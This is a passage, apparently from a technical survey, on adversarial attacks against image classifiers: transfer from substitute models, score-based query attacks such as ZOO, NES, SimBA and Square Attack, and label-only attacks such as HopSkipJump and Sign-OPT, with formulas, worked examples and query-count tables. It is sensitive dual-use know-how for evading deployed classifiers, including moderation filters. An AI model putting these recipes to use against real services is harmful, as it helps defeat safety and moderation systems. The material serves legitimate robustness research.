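1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a class t at random and alter the image slightly until the classifier answers t.
3. Label the altered image t. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "truck".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

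The new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabeled as a cat. The classifier still reached 43.7%, even though the visible content of its training images pointed to the wrong class. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one.

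One objection is that the small changes might have added some visible features of the new class. Gabriel Goh found that this can account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It is a poor explanation for the 43.7%, because relying on visible features would have lowered that score.

To connect fragile features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the relabelled images. The theory predicts this, but five designs are not many, and some may simply resemble ResNet-50 more in other ways.

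Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. An attack can succeed on the substitute by finding such a bug, but that does not help it against the target.

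Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of features people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Either way, adversarial examples can transfer as long as both models react to these features.

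### Gradient alignment and the choice of substitute

The angle in the worked example has a counterpart in any model that has a gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, show that, for a small change with l2 norm ε, the target's loss rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image and θ is the angle between that gradient and the substitute's. A white-box attack has cos θ = 1, so in this approximation no transfer attack can do better. The formula separates the target's own sensitivity, ‖∇ℓ‖, from how well the substitute matches it. A smooth target with small gradients is harder to fool whichever substitute the attacker uses.

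They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the target and the substitute. They trained a complex version and a simpler, more strongly regularised version of each model type (support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks). Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the damage transferred examples did relative to white-box ones. Complex targets were easier to fool than simple targets of the same type, and simple substitutes produced examples that transferred better (p < 0.05 for every type). Simple substitutes worked about as well with a fifth of the training images.

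A complex substitute has an irregular loss surface that changes with the training sample, so the attack settles on a nearby peak that the target may not have. Attacks on simple substitutes have to alter the image more, but the peaks they find are more likely to exist in other models. These experiments used small models, so they don't show that a simple network would be the best substitute for attacking a modern photograph classifier. They are consistent with the good results of methods that look for flat regions of the loss.

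The formula does not cover models without gradients, where transfer can depend on odd details. Demontis and colleagues found a decision tree that distinguished 8s from 9s by whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack that raised that pixel to 0.028 changed the answer. Random forests, which combine many trees, were easy to fool when the attack altered nearly every pixel slightly. In Android malware detection, where the attack could add only a few features to a program, forests were much more robust because few of the trees used those features.

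Two models can have aligned gradients even if they work very differently inside. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that store their intermediate results in coordinates rotated relative to each other but give identical answers, so any change to the image affects both equally. If an attacker could make the same change directly to both networks' intermediate results, the effect on the second network would be cos θ times the effect on the first, where θ now depends on the rotation. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, |cos θ| averages about 0.035, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

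The contrast held across ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the image worked nearly as well on other networks as on the ones used to craft them, but changes to an inner layer rarely transferred. This result does not count against the feature attacks described earlier, because they still work by changing the image. It suggests that a defender gains little from scrambling a network's internals if its answers stay the same.

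Models more similar to the target make better substitutes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved copies of a network during the last few passes through its training data and used them to attack the finished network. These copies scored above 0.93 on both of the paper's measures of transfer, where 1 means an adversarial example affects both models equally. Networks trained the same way from different random starting points did worse. An attacker who has an earlier version of a deployed model may therefore have an unusually good substitute.

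### When transfer fails

Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples that don't transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. The quadratic model could use the product of the two pixels, which predicts the class perfectly, but a linear model cannot represent a product. Small changes still fooled each model, but the change that fooled one did not fool the other. The artificial pattern was deliberately extreme, and the researchers left open whether any real data set has a similar effect.

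Targeted examples fail to transfer more often than untargeted ones because the target model has to make one particular mistake. Suppose the substitute and the target both give the cat photograph logits of 4 for "tabby", 3 for "lynx" and −1 for "toaster". An attack lowers "tabby" by 2.5 and raises "toaster" by 4.5 on the substitute, which now predicts "toaster" with a logit of 3.5. If the target's logits change half as much, they end at 2.75 for "tabby", 3 for "lynx" and 1.25 for "toaster". The target predicts "lynx", so the attack succeeds as an untargeted one but fails as a targeted one.

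The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how large the difference can be for the same methods. All examples in this table come from ResNet-50, and the targeted attacks had 300 steps rather than 10:

| Method | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted | Adversarially trained, untargeted | Adversarially trained, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
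| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% | 60.9% | 45.2% |

BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and DeCoWA warps it. Oddly, OPS has far more targeted success on the adversarially trained model than on VGG-16, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's summary that all of these targeted attacks have limited effect on defended models. The result needs replication, but it is a reason not to treat the other methods' near-zero success rates as a guarantee of robustness.

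Differences in training data can affect transfer by changing which features a model relies on. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. Demontis and colleagues trained a useful substitute on only 1,180 images, but these came from the same collection of digits as the target's training data. In an extreme case, two models that learn from entirely separate parts of the input would share no weaknesses, because a change crafted on one would alter only values that the other ignores.

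If the models' classes also differ, the substitute may lack the class that a targeted attacker wants the other model to predict. A substitute that has never learned "toaster", for example, has no toaster score and therefore no gradient towards it. The experiments in this section all used the same classes for both models, so they do not show how much success rates fall when the classes differ.

Adversarial training can reduce transfer considerably, though the early results are mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples, and it misclassified 19.6% of the examples crafted on an ordinary network. A comparable network without this training misclassified 89.4% of the examples crafted on itself. Examples crafted on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Adversarial training widened the average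 gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, so an attacker needed a change of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, still well within the budget of 5. The size of the changes used in training may explain part of the disagreement, since Papernot and colleagues found that training with small changes gave much less protection against transfer than training with large ones.

### Repeated attempts and hidden scores

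A low transfer rate protects a service only if the attacker has few attempts. If each candidate has a 5% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and at least one of 50 with probability 92%. Candidates made from the same photograph on the same substitute tend to fail together, so the real chance is lower. The attacker can counter this by varying the photograph, the substitute and the method. They may be able to tell which candidate worked just by noticing its effect, for example that a banned picture stays online.

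Goodfellow points out that an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input repeatedly. A classifier that resists 95% of transferred examples may still fail every time on that input. The attacker can also test candidates on other models before sending any to the target. In results from Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, untargeted examples crafted on four networks fooled a fifth network at least 94% of the time. Rate limits and account bans can restrict the number of attempts, but they are a separate defense that doesn't rely on transfer failing.

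Truncating the target's output makes no difference to a pure transfer attack, because the attacker computes the change to the image from the original image, the budget and the substitute's gradient, without reading anything from the target. In the worked example, B's score fell from 0.6 to −0.1 and its answer became "fox". That would have happened whether B reported its score, a shortened list or only the label, because hiding the score doesn't change B's weights or the image's margin. Every transfer rate in this section would likewise be the same if the target had returned only a label.

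Withholding scores can hinder an attacker who trains a substitute model on the target's outputs or uses queries to improve a transferred example. To make transfer itself less likely, a provider has to change how the model responds to altered images, for instance by training it for robustness or giving users differently trained copies.

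## Query attacks that see every class probability

An attacker who can query the target and read its full prediction vector can measure directly which small changes bring an image closer to a wrong label, so the attack does not depend on transfer from a substitute model. The difficulty is the number of queries required, which research since 2017 has reduced from millions to hundreds or fewer.

### Measuring one value at a time

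Without access to the network, an attacker can approximate the gradient with finite differences, which means moving a value slightly up and down and comparing the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slope for value i as

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is a loss that the attacker computes from the returned scores, eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i alone, and h is a small step, which they set to 0.0001. Each value takes two queries, so one full gradient for an Inception-v3 image takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. That would cost about $1,300 at the Clarifai price quoted earlier, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

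Chen and colleagues' attack therefore measures the slope for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, updating them before it picks another 128. For large photographs, it starts with a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to cover the whole image, which leaves only 3,072 values to adjust. For difficult images, it moves on to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

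For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log probability of the true class minus the log probability of the most likely other class. The attack succeeds when the loss falls below zero. As the first section showed, this loss equals the difference between the two classes' logits. The attacker can therefore compute from the outputs the same quantity that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner computed from the network's internal values in a leading white-box attack of the time.

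On MNIST digits, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted and 98.9% of targeted attacks, while transfer from a substitute trained by the method of Papernot and colleagues succeeded in at most 40.6% and 26.7%. On Inception-v3, untargeted ZOO attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs. Each attack could run for up to 1,500 rounds, with two queries for each of 128 values per round, or 384,000 queries per image. In a single targeted test, Chen and colleagues got the model to classify a bagel as a "grand piano", a class that initially had a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

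These tests ran on the researchers' own copies of the networks, which accept values of any precision. Neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image file are about 0.0039 apart, so saving the image would erase a step of 0.0001. An attacker would have to use larger steps against a service that accepts only such files.

### Measuring random directions

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries by shifting all the values at once in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient of a slightly smoothed score. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen class, and let u be a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The smoothed score is the average of F over noisy copies of the image:

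J(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. If θ = x + σu is a noisy copy and π(θ|x) is its probability density, then J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ|x) dθ. Only the density depends on x, so the attacker can differentiate J without differentiating the network:

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇ₓπ(θ|x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇ₓ log π(θ|x)]

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π. For normal noise, log π(θ|x) is −‖θ − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², or u/σ. This gives

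∇J(x) = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u]

The attacker could estimate this average from a random sample, but the result would be very noisy, because each direction is multiplied by the whole score and not just by the part that changed. Ilyas and colleagues therefore query each direction together with its opposite. Since u and −u are equally likely, the average stays the same, and the part of the score that the two queries share cancels out. With n pairs, the estimate is

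g = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

This takes 2n queries however large the image is. The attacker then uses g in place of the exact gradient in the iterated sign step from the section on substitutes:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + η · sign(gₜ))

The step size is η. Ilyas and colleagues write the step with a minus sign, which is correct for minimizing a loss. To raise the probability of the chosen class, the attacker uses a plus sign.

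An estimate from a few pairs is typically nearly at right angles to the true gradient. For 25 pairs and 268,203 values, the cosine of the angle between the two is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so a small step of a given l2 length along the estimate typically raises the score only about 1% as much as one along the true gradient. But the estimate takes only 50 queries, while one full finite-difference gradient takes 536,406, enough for more than 10,000 such estimates. Ilyas and colleagues also add momentum.

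In the targeted test on Inception-v3 described in the first section, this attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

### An example with two values

Suppose an image has only two values, a and b, both equal to 0.5, and the model knows only the classes "tabby" and "lynx". It computes the probability of "lynx" as 1/(1 + exp(−(8a − 4b − 3))), a formula the attacker does not know. The probability starts at 0.269, so the label is "tabby". The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1 and queries two random pairs with σ = 0.01:

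| Direction u | F(x + σu) | F(x − σu) | Difference divided by 2σ | Multiplied by u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −1.1) | 0.2874 | 0.2512 | 1.81 | (1.09, −1.99) |
| (−1.3, −0.4) | 0.2520 | 0.2866 | −1.73 | (2.25, 0.69) |

The average of the last column is g = (1.67, −0.65). The true gradient is (1.57, −0.79), so the estimate is slightly off but has the right signs. The attacker raises a and lowers b by η = 0.05, which gives (0.55, 0.45), where "lynx" has a probability of 0.401. If the next estimate has the same signs, the second step leads to (0.60, 0.40), where the probability reaches 0.550 and the label changes to "lynx". A third step in this direction would exceed the budget, and Clip would return the image to (0.60, 0.40).

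For an image with only two values, finite differences would also take four queries per gradient. NES saves queries only when the image has many more values than the attack uses pairs of queries.

### Keeping changes that help

An attacker can also make progress without estimating a gradient at all. SimBA, an attack that Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, implemented in under 20 lines of code, works like this:

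1. Pick a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, without reusing any.
2. Add a small step in that direction and query the target. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the step.
3. Otherwise, subtract the step instead, query again, and keep the change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was. Return to step 1 until the label changes.

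For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps a step if it raises the probability of the target class.

In the two-value example, let each step be 0.05. Raising a increases the probability of "lynx" from 0.269 to 0.354, so the attacker keeps the change. Raising b then reduces the probability to 0.310, so the attacker lowers b instead, which gives 0.401. The image reaches (0.55, 0.45) after three queries, while the first NES step took four to reach the same point.

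The attacker would have made the same choices if the score had risen from 0.269 to only 0.270. As *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) points out, SimBA uses the sign of each slope and ignores its size. The attacker only needs to know whether the score went up or down in each comparison, but the scores must have enough digits to show the change.

The choice of directions matters more than precise measurement. SimBA can change one colour of one pixel at a time or, in the version named SimBA-DCT, add smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image. In one test on ResNet-50, moving forwards or backwards along a direction lowered the true class's probability for 73% of the single-pixel directions and 98% of the waves. Because the directions are perpendicular, T steps of length s change the image by an l2 norm of at most s√T. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues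 used, the norm is at most 4 after 400 steps.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, apply the same idea to whole patches of the image. In their l-infinity version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random. They then repeatedly pick a square at a random position and choose +ε or −ε afresh for each colour inside it. They query the result and keep it only if the following loss falls:

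L = p(true class) − max p(any other class)

The squares start at 5% of the image area, about 50 by 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and shrink as the attack goes on. From the first query on, nearly every pixel value differs from the original by the full ε. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, whereas SimBA cannot undo a step.

Square perturbations suit convolutional networks, whose filters each process a small square patch. On ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared squares with the same number of randomly scattered pixels, keeping one sign per colour channel in both cases. The attack took an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with scattered pixels.

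Random search can also outperform gradient-based attacks when gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hardened against l-infinity changes, but used an l2 budget of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

### Query counts on undefended models

The most direct comparison of these methods also comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues. They ran untargeted attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets:

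| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (96.6%) | 727 (98.6%) | 394 (98.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (99.0%) | 129 (99.9%) | 95 (99.7%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (99.7%) | 73 (100%) | 31 (100%) |

Bandits, which Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry introduced in 2018, estimates the gradient with fewer queries. It reuses information from earlier steps, because successive gradients resemble each other, and treats neighbouring pixels as a block, because their gradients tend to be similar. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's values, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones.

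An untargeted attack can succeed with very little searching. Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first query, made before the attacker had used any feedback, succeeded on about 35% of images for Inception-v3.

The contribution of the scores is clearer in targeted attacks, which take many more queries than untargeted ones. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) ran Square Attack on 300 photographs against ResNet-50, again with ε = 0.05. Untargeted and targeted attacks both succeeded on every image, but the untargeted attacks took 60 queries on average and the targeted ones 2,317. With SimBA on the same type of network, Guo and colleagues averaged 1,665 queries for untargeted attacks, with 98.6% success, and 7,899 for targeted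 ones, with 100% success.

SimBA's figures are not directly comparable with the others, because Guo and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the change. They reported 97.8% untargeted success for SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only changes with an l2 norm of at most 5, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%. Square Attack used slightly more queries on average, 616 against 582, but its average included difficult images on which SimBA-DCT failed. On images where every attack they compared succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 563.

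All of these networks are also fairly old. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query attacks under one setup and found that newer designs such as ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted them better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did. Every kind of attack also needed more queries for images far from the model's decision boundary. Tens or hundreds of queries are therefore realistic for untargeted attacks on older undefended networks, but newer models may require more.

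### Saving queries with a substitute

Random directions waste queries because most of them barely affect the scores. An attacker who has a substitute model can use it to compute more promising directions, then check them against the target's scores. If a direction doesn't work on the target, the attacker has wasted only a query or two and can continue the attack.

Tashiro and colleagues used a substitute model to choose search directions, a method called output diversified sampling (ODS). For each direction, they multiply the substitute's logits by random weights, add them up, and compute the gradient of the sum. Moving the image along this gradient strongly changes some combination of the substitute's scores, and usually the target's scores as well. In one test, these directions varied the target's output about ten times as much as random noise did. Directions from an untrained substitute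 had no such effect.

SimBA averaged 242 queries for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 when it used directions from four substitute models, compared with 909 for SimBA-DCT. For targeted attacks, the averages were 3,503 and 7,114, respectively.

The benefit can be even larger for gradient estimation. RGF, a method much like NES, measures slopes along random directions, and P-RGF steers those directions towards the substitute's gradient. Tashiro and colleagues compared both with their own ODS-RGF, using a single ResNet-34 as the substitute, ResNet-50 as the target and a limit of 10,000 queries:

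| Attack (l-infinity, ε = 0.05) | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no substitute | 97.0% | 520 | 25.0% | 2,971 |
| P-RGF | 99.7% | 88 | 65.3% | 2,123 |
| ODS-RGF | 100% | 74 | 92.0% | 985 |

The attacker seems to gain most by computing directions for each image. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested SimBA with a fixed set of directions derived from adversarial gradients. These directions worked much better than single pixels, but no better than the smooth waves of SimBA-DCT, which require no substitute model.

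The simplest way to combine transfer and query attacks is to try transfer first. Suya and colleagues used a group of substitute models to make a candidate adversarial example for each image, then ran Square Attack only on the images whose candidate failed to fool the target. Square Attack alone and the combined attack both succeeded on 100% of images, but the combination reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117. ODS-RGF, which also used substitutes, succeeded on 97.7% with an average of 1,242 queries.

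Suya and colleagues took the setting for this comparison from Tashiro and colleagues: 300 ImageNet photographs that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly, ε = 0.05, and four substitute models also trained on ImageNet. The results for Square Attack and ODS-RGF match those that Tashiro and colleagues report for random target classes with a limit of 60,000 queries, so the attacks were targeted.

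The saving depends almost entirely on how often the candidates transfer. If a share s of them succeed and the remaining images need 2,317 queries each, the average is about (1 − s) × 2,317. An average of 117 therefore implies that about 95% of the candidates transferred, which is well above the best targeted results from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 and ViT in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. At the 18% rate that Liu and colleagues achieved against Clarifai, the average would be about 1,900 queries, so the substitutes would save little.

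It is also not certain which substitutes produced the candidates. For details of the transfer step, Suya and colleagues refer to an appendix that lists a different group of substitutes, including a ResNet-50, and gives a slightly larger default budget of 16/255. If they used that group here, one substitute had the same architecture as the target, and 117 is probably too low for an attack on an unfamiliar model.

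In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best attacks with access to scores also all combined queries with a substitute. MCG came first, with P-RGF close behind, and Square Attack was the best of the random search methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such comparisons leave out the resources needed to train the substitutes, which are considerable for ImageNet. An attacker can avoid this training by downloading a suitable network, but may not find one for a specialised classifier. Even a poorly matched substitute can be useful. In a label-only attack, Tashiro and colleagues saved queries with substitutes trained on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those of the attacked images.

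### Which scores the attacker reads

Although these attacks assume access to the full prediction vector, they use very little of it. SimBA needs only the probability of the true class in an untargeted attack, or of the target class in a targeted one. The NES attack reads only the target class. ZOO and the untargeted Square Attack compare two classes, and Zheng and colleagues give this as the general form for attacks that use scores:

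Untargeted: Δ = p(true class) − max p(any other class)

Targeted: Δ = max p(any other class) − p(target class)

The attacker tries to reduce Δ to zero. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, each calculation of Δ uses only two probabilities. The strongest rival may change during the attack, but the attacker never needs to know how the rest of the probability is divided among the weaker classes.

Until an untargeted attack changes the label, the true class has the highest score and the most likely wrong class has the second highest, so a service that returns only the top two scores still provides both numbers the attack needs. Suya and colleagues note that most untargeted attacks can therefore run on truncated outputs without modification.

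A targeted attacker may not see the target class at all, as with "toaster" in the cat example. For the bagel photograph, the fifth-ranked class, "dough", had a probability of 0.01%, and "grand piano" started far below that. An attacker who received only the top five scores would have had no "grand piano" score to increase.

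## Query attacks that see only the predicted label

Hard-label attacks, also called decision-based attacks, use only the predicted label. The gradient estimates from the previous section don't work here because almost every small change to the input leaves the label unchanged. In the example with two values, all four probes around (0.5, 0.5) would return "tabby", so every difference, and therefore the estimate, would be zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains that the attacker faces a step function, which gives a gradient method no slope to follow.

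The predicted label changes only at the model's decision boundary. Near the boundary, a tiny change to the image can flip the label, so each query gives the attacker information. The attacker can locate the boundary precisely by binary search. Given one image labelled "tabby" and another labelled "lynx", they query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks, and bring it closer to the original.

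### Walking along the boundary

The first such attack to work on large photograph classifiers was the Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It works like this:

1. Start from an image with a wrong label. For an untargeted attack, this can be random noise. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the result.
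3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if it still has a wrong label. Otherwise go back to the previous one. Return to step 2.

A targeted attacker accepts only the target label in these tests. The attack adjusts its step lengths as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should remain adversarial. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer move closer to the original input.

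On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack changed images about as little as white-box attacks did. Its median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both white-box. But it took 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradients. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900.

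Attackers who don't need the smallest possible change can stop much sooner. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues altered a photograph of a Dalmatian step by step towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no trace of the dog, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Like the substitute attack, the Boundary Attack gets past defensive distillation. On MNIST digits, it needed a median squared change of 0.0042 on a distilled network and 0.0036 on the ordinary one, so distillation moved the boundary very little.

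### Counting probes on each side

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failed step also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes. Let φ(x) be +1 if the model gives image x a label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. At a point xₜ on the boundary, the attacker sends B probes in random directions u_b of length 1 and computes

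ĝ = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(xₜ + δ · u_b) · u_b

The attack averages the directions, giving a positive sign to those that lead to a wrong label and a negative sign to the others. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, and Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks.

Take the two-value model again, which answers "lynx" wherever 8a − 4b is above 3. The original image is (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker has reached the boundary at (0.55, 0.35), which is 0.158 away. They send four probes with δ = 0.01:

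| Direction u | Label | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, −0.80) | lynx | +1 | (0.60, −0.80) |
| (−0.80, −0.60) | tabby | −1 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | tabby | −1 | (−0.28, −0.96) |
| (0.96, 0.28) | lynx | +1 | (0.96, 0.28) |

The average of the last column is (0.52, −0.22). The true gradient points along (2, −1), so the estimate is off by less than 4 degrees. The attacker moves 0.158 in the estimated direction, to (0.696, 0.288), which is well inside the "lynx" region. A binary search back towards the original then finds the boundary at (0.581, 0.412), 0.120 from the original. No "lynx" image is closer than 0.112.

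HopSkipJump repeats this cycle, using 100√t probes in round t. It first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t, then halves it until the model returns a label the attacker wants. Because the binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, more than half of the probes tend to return +1. The attack therefore subtracts the average of φ from each value before multiplying, which makes the estimate less noisy.

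Reducing each probe to a plus or minus sign loses surprisingly little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive the average squared cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient. For q perpendicular probes in an image with d values, it is

(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With 100 probes and 150,528 values, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.021. An attacker who could read the exact slope along the same 100 directions would get about 0.026, so at the boundary the label gives about 80% of the alignment that full scores would. A label-only attack needs more queries mostly because it has to find the boundary and return to it after every step.

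Rounding in 8-bit image files is an even bigger obstacle here than for ZOO. HopSkipJump sets δ to the current distance divided by d, so at a distance of 10, each probe changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. Probes large enough to still change the image after rounding follow the boundary less accurately.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

Cheng and colleagues avoid the step function by changing what the attacker minimises. Their attack, Opt, treats the direction of the change as the unknown and asks how far the boundary lies in that direction:

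g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ c(x)

This distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, even though the label changes abruptly. In the two-value model, the boundary is 0.125 away if the attacker only raises a, and 0.118 away if they raise a and lower b by equal amounts. The attacker can measure g by binary search, estimate its gradient by finite differences, and turn θ to shorten the distance, but each measurement of g takes tens of queries.

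Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, reduced this to one query per probe. The attacker already knows g(θ) for the current direction and wants to know only whether a slightly different direction is better. They therefore query the image at the old distance in the new direction. If its label is wrong, the boundary there must be nearer. In the two-value model, a query 0.125 away in the second direction returns "lynx", which is enough to show that this direction beats the first. Sign-OPT adds up 200 random directions, each with the sign it got from this test, and updates θ:

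θ ← θ − η · (1/Q) · Σ_q sign(g(θ + ε · u_q) − g(θ)) · u_q

Here Q is the number of directions and ε is a small step, not the perturbation budget. The attacker needs a full binary search only after each update.

*RayS* (2020) does not estimate gradients. It considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, which suits an l-infinity budget. The attack begins with +1 everywhere and measures the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other, then in quarters, eighths and so on, keeping each flip that shortens this distance. RayS works only for untargeted l-infinity attacks. A later variant, ADBA, compares two flips at a time and avoids measuring exact distances where it can.

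### Better starting points and faster convergence

Recent methods reduce the number of queries needed at both the start and the end of the search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the starting direction. DPAttack splits the original image into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies across them, and generates random noise with a similar mix of frequencies. The signs of this noise form the starting direction, which takes no queries to construct. On ResNet-50, this direction met the boundary at an average l-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's starting direction and 0.363 for ordinary Gaussian noise. DPAttack then flips the signs of connected patches that share a sign, because RayS's fixed blocks would cut through them.

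Xu and colleagues speed up the later search with momentum. Their method, ARS-OPT, combines the current direction with a running record of earlier updates and estimates the gradient at the resulting point. They prove that, for an idealised version, the remaining error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which may not hold for a real network.

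A substitute model can also supply promising directions. PARS-OPT adds the substitute's gradients to the random probes of ARS-OPT. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) introduce SQBA, which follows the substitute's directions until the attack stops making progress and then switches to HopSkipJump's probes. They report about five times the success rate of earlier label-only attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

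### Distances after a fixed number of queries

Most of these attacks look for the smallest change that works, so many papers report the average or median distance instead of a success rate. The two measures can rank attacks differently. After 30,000 queries in the Sign-OPT tests on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack had a higher average distance than Opt (17.40 against 16.77) but had brought more images within an l2 distance of 3 (16.6% against 14.0%).

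Chen and colleagues compared three early attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives median l2 distances:

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
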